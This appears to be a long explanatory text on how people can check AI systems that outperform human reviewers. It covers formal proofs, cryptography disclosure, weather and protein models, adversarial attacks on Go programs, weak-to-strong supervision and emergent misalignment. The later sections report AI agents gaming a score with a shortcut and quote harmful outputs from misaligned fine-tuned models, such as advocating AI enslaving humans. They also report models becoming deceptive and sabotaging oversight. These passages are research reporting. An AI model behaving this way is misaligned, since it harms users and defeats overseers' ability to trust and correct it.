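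The physicist David Gross chaired the group that set out to interpret the result, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Gross and four colleagues first checked whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

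A proof that an object exists shows only that something has the properties listed in the theorem. If the list is too short, a different object may satisfy it, and the proof can be valid without being about the intended one. The committee wrote stronger tests and OpenAI's construction passed them, so the construction was sound and the flaw was in the formal statement. It took specialists in the theory to notice the flaw, because an expert in Lean alone would not know which properties were missing.

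The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof compiles with or without references. Proper credit matters for fairness and careers, and it helps reviewers concentrate on what is new by showing them which parts of an argument specialists have already studied.

A formal proof also cannot show that a result matters, since Lean certifies a trivial identity in the same way as a great theorem. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's release includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking too. They judge the zeta result to be unprecedented and say that it makes many other theorems unconditional and has no practical use. Its apparent importance also depends on when it is judged, because AI helped to prove the full Riemann hypothesis only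 a month later.

The committee kept the Yang–Mills proof materials to itself while it worked, which caused much controversy. In its November statement, it defended a short, fixed delay so that a proof can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But it conceded that the group applying such a rule should not also set it, and released everything it still held, marked as unassessed.

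### A panel on lattice cryptography

When a result affects security, somebody has to decide what to do about it as well as whether it is true. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on problems that are hard to solve, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Governments are adopting lattice systems because quantum computers could break many older systems. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, and Lean has checked the proofs.

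The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. "Structured" means that the grid has extra symmetry, which makes keys smaller but may also help an attacker. The other term describes how the work grows with the size *n* of the problem. For *n* = 1,024, the number of steps might be:

| Growth | Example | Steps when *n* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
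| Polynomial | *n*<sup>3</sup> | 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion |
| Quasi-polynomial | *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> | 2<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Exponential | 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 2<sup>1,024</sup>, about 10<sup>308</sup> |

These formulas are only illustrations, but they show why a proved theorem can leave the practical question open. An algorithm of the middle kind is a huge theoretical advance over exponential search, but it may still be far too slow to run. It may also solve a different problem from the one a real system uses.

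A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, said three days after publication that it remained confident in them.

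The panel's finding about the present is more reliable than its forecast. Specialists can compare an algorithm with a standard even if they could not have invented the algorithm, but their sense of how quickly attacks improve comes from decades when only people were improving them. The advice to keep moving to the new standards is still reasonable, because quantum computers are a known threat to the older systems.

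### Findings that nobody outside can check

The lattice papers are public, so any cryptographer who distrusts the panel can look for a mistake. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced other findings that outsiders cannot examine. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and gives no methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards.

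Open checking conflicts with safe disclosure in cryptography because the evidence for a weakness usually also shows how to exploit it. Mathematicians could examine the zeta paper within hours of its release at no risk to anyone, whereas a full account of a flaw in a system that banks use would reach criminals as quickly as reviewers. Software companies often keep flaws secret for a few months while they write a fix. Replacing the cryptography in millions of devices takes years, so the secrecy would have to last much longer than the delay for which the Yang–Mills committee drew criticism.

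Some outside evidence supports the December findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though the agency had learned of it from the US government. Both companies also moved their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that suggests they believe the finding. But security managers elsewhere have to trust people with commercial or national interests about the size and urgency of the problem.

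Cryptography offers partial solutions to this. If a company could break a system in practice, an outsider could encrypt a random message with a new key and ask the company to decrypt it, which would demonstrate the attack without revealing the method. This test doesn't work for a weakness that makes an attack easier than people thought but still impractical. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they know a proof without disclosing it, would cover more cases. But the claim has to be public, and attackers may learn where to look just from the name of the algorithm.

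Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument because a third group with a similar model could do the same. Secrecy therefore provides only limited time, which organisations should use to replace vulnerable systems. Restricting access to the model, as Anthropic had already done with one skilled at hacking, slows others' efforts to find weaknesses but makes outside checking even harder.

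### Hurricanes

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast against the storm itself within five days, without an expert panel. They measure the distance between the predicted and actual centres, and the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds. The model can't influence the outcome, and nobody can have leaked it because it hasn't happened when the model makes its forecast.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model does very well by this standard. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In September, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season so far (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026).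 The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. It did better on paths even though the official forecasters can consult its output before they publish.

However, average error mostly reflects performance on ordinary storms, and people need the forecast most for extraordinary ones. Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air and heat move, and those laws also apply to a storm of unprecedented strength. An AI model learns from past weather, which may include no comparable storm.

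Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on another AI weather model, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every hurricane of Category 3 or above from its training data and had it forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It predicted much weaker ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, it did better in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A city could get a good forecast for a storm stronger than any in its own history, as long as the training data includes a similar one from another ocean. It is unknown whether DeepMind's newer model shares the weakness.

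Real cases will take a long time to answer the question, because rare events provide few tests. If a model forecasts 20 extreme storms without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.86<sup>20</sup>) of getting through all 20. Twenty such storms might take decades to occur, and developers will replace the model many times before then. It is quicker to retrain the model without the most extreme cases and then test it on them, as Sun and colleagues did, and developers could do this in any field with a long record of outcomes.

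### An answer key with mistakes

Most scientific questions can't be checked against a formal proof or an outcome that arrives within days, so researchers usually compare a model's answers with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) does this for theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished research calculations with definite final answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

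Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Mistakes in an answer key written by experts limit the score of any model that is better than the experts. If five of the 50 official answers were wrong, for example, a perfect model would score 90%, lower than a model that made the same mistakes as the experts.

Rechecking each disagreement between the model and the answer key solves most of this, and takes far less work than solving every problem twice. But rechecking only the disagreements can bias the result, because it can raise the model's score and never lower it. An answer that the model and the key both got wrong in the same way stays marked as correct. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. The method also requires a person who can follow the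 model's working and recognise it as right, which is realistic for a one-day calculation but less so for a 199-page proof.

### Testing for contradictions

In some fields nobody knows the right answer, but a reviewer can still check whether a model contradicts itself. If two of its answers can't both be right, the model has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested three systems this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess engine stronger than any human gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse and then better again, which is impossible. A model deciding on bail released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

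If a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, a gambler can sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. The guaranteed profit of 20 cents measures how inconsistent the model's probabilities are. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that language models that did better on tests like this also tended to make more accurate forecasts, judged against the real outcomes. Consistency can therefore give an early indication of forecast quality on questions that will take years to resolve.

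Consistency tests are most useful for finding faults, and they can't replace checks against outcomes. A model that answers 50% to every question and to its opposite passes the gambler's test but provides no information. A model whose answers follow a coherent but mistaken theory of a disease will be no less consistent than one whose answers follow the right theory. If developers train on consistency scores, they may also get models that are more consistent but no more accurate.

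### Supervising a stronger model

Training raises the same difficulty as evaluation, since a developer has to reward good answers in a field where people can't reliably recognise them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then measured the performance gap recovered:

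PGR = (*S*<sub>weak labels</sub> − *W*) / (*S*<sub>true labels</sub> − *W*)

*W* is the small model's accuracy, and the two *S* terms are the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels and on correct ones. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 72% with the small model's labels but would have scored 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR would be 0 if the large model merely imitated the small one.

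The students usually did better than their teachers, probably because the large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and needs the labels mainly to identify the task. It can ignore a teacher's random errors because they form no pattern, but it can learn the systematic ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that lets the student keep an answer it is confident in when the teacher disagrees. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task closest to how real assistants are trained, simple fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

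Anthropic returned to the problem in 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two of its researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, then reached 0.97. Their best method recovered only about half of the gap on programming tasks, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some of the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One had the student ignore the teacher and choose the most common answer to each mathematics question, because that answer was usually correct.

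Anthropic's researchers could catch the shortcut and calculate a PGR because they had the correct answers, which the experiment treated as unavailable. A developer training a model beyond human ability would have no correct labels from which to calculate the formula's denominator. The experiments also use knowledge that people had already written down, which the large model may have absorbed in pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make weak labels look more effective than they would be for superhuman knowledge, which no human text contains.

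## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak strategies

Researchers can measure a Go program's strength from its results, without understanding its moves. By that measure, the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. But in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat one of these programs in almost every game, even though the opponent lost to amateurs.

### How KataGo learns and how strong it is

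In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, an open-source program published in 2019, learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, so it has no shortage of data. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore likely continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves the search preferred and its estimates match the final results. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games to learn from. By 2022 KataGo had learned from about 57 million games.

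*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated KataGo's rating from that of an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The paper assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, then used games between programs to estimate how much stronger KataGo was. With 512 visits per move, KataGo's Elo rating came to about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98% for KataGo.

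The chain works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who usually beats B also usually beats anyone B usually beats. Strength is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors, and it turned out not to be in Go either.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games, first against weak early versions and then against the strongest one. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It couldn't read or change KataGo's parameters, and it could make only legal moves.

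The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary beat KataGo even without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
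|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate falls just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

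The adversary is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows a novice from the research team beating it convincingly. A single rating can't describe its strength, because a rating based only on its games against KataGo, the strongest program, would be over 5,100, far above any human's.

People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it on a closed one.

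### Three attempts at repair

The weakness looked easy to fix, because a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three fixes by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had made the first repair in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained KataGo could defeat the original adversary but not later ones. One of these used a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After the developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training, Tseng and colleagues found another cyclic attack that worked.

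The second repair alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then the adversary trained against the repaired KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time but still lost to new ones.

The third repair replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top humans but had the same weakness.

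| Repair | New attack | Visits per move | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
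| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary almost always lost when KataGo searched more deeply, whereas the original attack had won 97.3% of games against the unrepaired program at the same depth. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train its target, and training the adversary from the last round took 26%.

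Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But a defender who wants to be safe from unknown attacks has to do the search as well.

A commenter on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that KataGo might be close to handling these positions correctly, with only a bug or two to fix, or might have so many flaws that a new adversary could always find another. The repairs so far fit the second possibility better, although most of the new attacks still used a ring. A person would see these attacks as minor variations on one idea, but KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

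Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. It gave KataGo unlimited data, but with too little variety. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If it hasn't learned that a ring is vulnerable, neither side attacks one, so the training games rarely include the attacks that would expose the weakness.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not removed the weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional layers with a transformer and reported far fewer losses to the cyclic adversary, down from a starting rate of 70.44%. But that adversary was trained against other programs, so the result doesn't show how the new network would do against one trained to beat it. KataGo's release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announce experimental support for training transformers. This may make KataGo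 stronger, but the failed repair suggests that it won't be enough to stop the attack.

Another proposal is to train a program against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in another two-player game. The resulting players were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but each still lost more than half its games to an opponent trained specifically against it.

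In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, as 凤凰网 reported. Because of the head start, the match doesn't show that humans have caught up. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), two stones are worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours per game. He won by playing solidly and avoiding complicated fights, not by tricking the program. Pelrine, by contrast, could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still beat it with an otherwise weak strategy.

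Ke Jie, the former champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, made a similar point on a livestream in August. According to 凤凰网, he said that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. That is plausible, since several programs trained in a similar way share the flaw, but outsiders can't test it because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

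### Average and worst-case performance

A system's average-case error counts each possible input according to how often it occurs. Its worst-case error is the error on whichever input it handles worst. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the system gets it wrong, then

average-case error = Σ *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*)

worst-case error = max *e*(*x*)

Suppose invoice fraud comes in 1,000 equally common forms. A program always catches 999 of them and always misses the other, while a human auditor misses 5% of cases of every form. The program's average-case error is 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the auditor's, but its worst-case error is 100%, compared with the auditor's 5%. If fraudsters discover the gap, the program becomes worse than the auditor once about one in 20 of them uses it, and it catches nobody if they all do.

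KataGo is superhuman at winning ordinary games, but it makes blunders that a person would avoid. The claim that there are no superhuman Go programs is therefore true only of avoiding such blunders.

Only solving the game, which means working out the best reply to every possible move, would guarantee good play against every opponent. Researchers have solved Go only on small boards, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) continues that work. The full board allows about 10<sup>172</sup> positions, so Tseng and colleagues use two more practical standards, both of which KataGo fails: a program should not make losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, and an attacker should need a great deal of computing to find a way to beat it.

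### Where somebody is looking for flaws

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to build a reliable system. KataGo plays far above human level, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and training already pits the program against an opponent that plays to win. A system that reads arbitrary documents gives an attacker many more options.

Go is also unusually convenient for attackers because they can play a million games against a fixed copy of the program at no risk. A fraudster can't submit a million test invoices to a bank without being noticed, and the bank can change its software during the attack. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Language models learn from text by millions of people, so their weaknesses may have different causes from those of a Go program that has learned only by playing itself.

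Fraud detection, security and contested legal work have opponents who look for flaws and adapt. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. Many of these rounds belonged to the same continuing contests, so they are not independent trials, but they show that stopping the original attack is little evidence that a repair has made the software secure.

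Most professional work has no such opponent. The currency error in the Caldervane reports, for example, came from careless typing, not an attempt to deceive. In such work, the average-case error is usually the better guide, and a rare blind spot may do little harm. As far as Wang and colleagues know, enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years without exploiting the flaws that the team found. But the average is reliable only while the inputs stay similar, and an extreme storm can give a weather model unfamiliar inputs even without an opponent.

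Optimisation can also take the place of an opponent, as it did when training on rubrics produced models that exploited the judge's mistakes.

### Proteins with no room for the drug

Blind spots can also be tested outside games, in chemistry. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and "co-folding" models such as AlphaFold 3 predict both the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When the pocket's location is supplied, AlphaFold 3's accuracy rises to over 93%, compared with about 60% for traditional physics-based software.

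Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such models respond to changes that should stop a ligand from binding. They altered the protein's building blocks, called amino acids, wherever these touched the ligand, in three ways:

- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ligand in place.
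- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid that had very different properties.

They first tried this on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. With the glycine version, all four models still put ATP in its usual place. With the pocket full of phenylalanine, some moved it a little, but two left it entirely inside, and several predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The original protein was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on one that was not. Three of the four models again barely moved the ligand, and the fourth had failed to place it correctly even before the changes.

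They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, it kept the ligand in the same position after they disrupted the pocket. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% had the ligand in its original place, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

These figures also show that the model responded to the changes in many cases. In a separate test that made a sugar progressively less suited to its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out, while another model, Chai-1, moved it out at once. Masters and colleagues relied on chemical reasoning to decide what should happen, without making the altered proteins in a laboratory. That reasoning is strongest for the phenylalanine test, because a ligand can't occupy space that is already full. It is weaker for the glycine test, because a ligand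 might still bind loosely in the empty pocket.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the models' accuracy on real complexes depended strongly on how similar a complex was to their training data. A chemist might have less reason to ignore this than the related failure on a pocket lined entirely with phenylalanine, which nature would rarely produce. Drug developers often look for molecules unlike any already known, so the average score may be least informative for their most valuable questions.

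Screening makes this worse. When a chemist uses a model to rank a million candidate molecules and keeps the highest-scoring ones, the selection favours molecules whose binding the model overestimates, even though the chemist is not trying to fool it. Laboratory tests can catch these mistakes, but only after someone has paid to make the molecules.

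## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour everywhere

Developers usually specialise a general model by fine-tuning it on examples from one field. This can weaken some of the model's other abilities and change how it treats people on subjects the examples don't cover. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to many kinds of harmless questions.

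### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary programming help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time.

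The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model a small set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) reported that when a user complained of being fed up with their husband, the model proposed having him killed. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted there, put the rate of harmful answers at up to about 50% in newer models.

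A control model trained on secure answers did not show this effect. Another was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. It also stayed well behaved on the unrelated questions, so insecure code alone was not the cause. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples was harming someone who trusted it.

### Bad advice in professional fields

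Other researchers soon produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested fine-tuning in eight fields, including health, law, education and personal finance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning it on insecure code, while none of the correct sets had this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi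 scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This is a problem for developers because a reviewer is much more likely to miss a subtle mistake. The team also mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only when 75% of the code answers were.

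Real professional records, such as those from Penda's clinics, also contain many mistakes. But the wrong answers in these experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong, and honest human mistakes may not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

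Reinforcement learning can also cause this effect. The team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields, and it became broadly misaligned in many cases. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not give the usual harmful answers, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. These results matter to developers who train on rubrics, because a weak judge also rewards wrong answers.

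### Why the broad change may be easier

Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice makes it more likely to give such advice, and this could happen in two ways. The model could learn a narrow rule to give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else. Or it could strengthen a general trait, such as the manner of a malicious or careless character, which makes bad advice more likely on every subject. Pretraining text contains many villains, so the model already has the trait and needs only a small change to bring it out. The fine-tuning data contains no good answers on other subjects, so nothing in it discourages the general trait.

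Wang and colleagues looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice.
2. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activity, which is called steering, and kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
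3. They searched for the text that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

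Training on bad advice also makes some features less active, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025). One of these features is normally most active where the assistant's turn begins, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. The training therefore seems to weaken the model's helpful character as well as strengthen a bad one.

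In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

There is also some direct evidence that the narrow rule is hard to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but they did not find a strong example.

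### How little it takes to reverse

If fine-tuning has mostly strengthened a trait, a little good data might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with 6,000 answers containing insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

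The repair is less complete than it appears from those figures. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly above their original level even after longer training. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so its training had apparently removed the broad trait but only part of the narrow behaviour.

The speed of the repair may also depend on incidental features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become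 misaligned again.

More worryingly, the repair may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing in good data, training on helpful and harmless conversations afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not adopt it by default. Each could produce a model that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The persona account can explain this, because good examples on other subjects penalise a trait that is always active but not one that appears only in contexts resembling the bad data.

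### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about how consistent the supposed persona is. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Some versions that behaved harmfully also described themselves as misaligned, as a single bad character would, but others described themselves as aligned.

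*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that explanations based on internal features rely on complicated manipulations and subjective definitions. This is a fair criticism of the labels, since "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation of some striking passages. It is less convincing against the steering results, which show that changing the feature changes the behaviour, whatever the feature is called.

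The measurements are in dispute too. Most studies use Betley's eight questions or a slightly larger set. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, with 3,202 test items outside the field of training. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

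Δ = (*r*<sub>after</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>before</sub>)

where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A model that goes from 60% to 77% has used up 0.17 of the remaining 0.40, so Δ is about 0.43.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and the average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They found no clear relationship between the effect and model size, although one expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain had said that the most capable models were the most prone to it. The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging but may not last. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, averaged only 0.079 but had a Δ of 0.425 for deception.

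A single misalignment score can hide such differences. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on Betley's questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

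### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when every training example is accurate and harmless. This is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, but the two problems appear in response to different prompts. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, and it may still refuse dangerous requests. Rao and colleagues found little sign of misalignment when they tried a standard set of harmful requests. A model with weakened refusals can answer ordinary questions pleasantly and accurately but help when someone asks for something dangerous.

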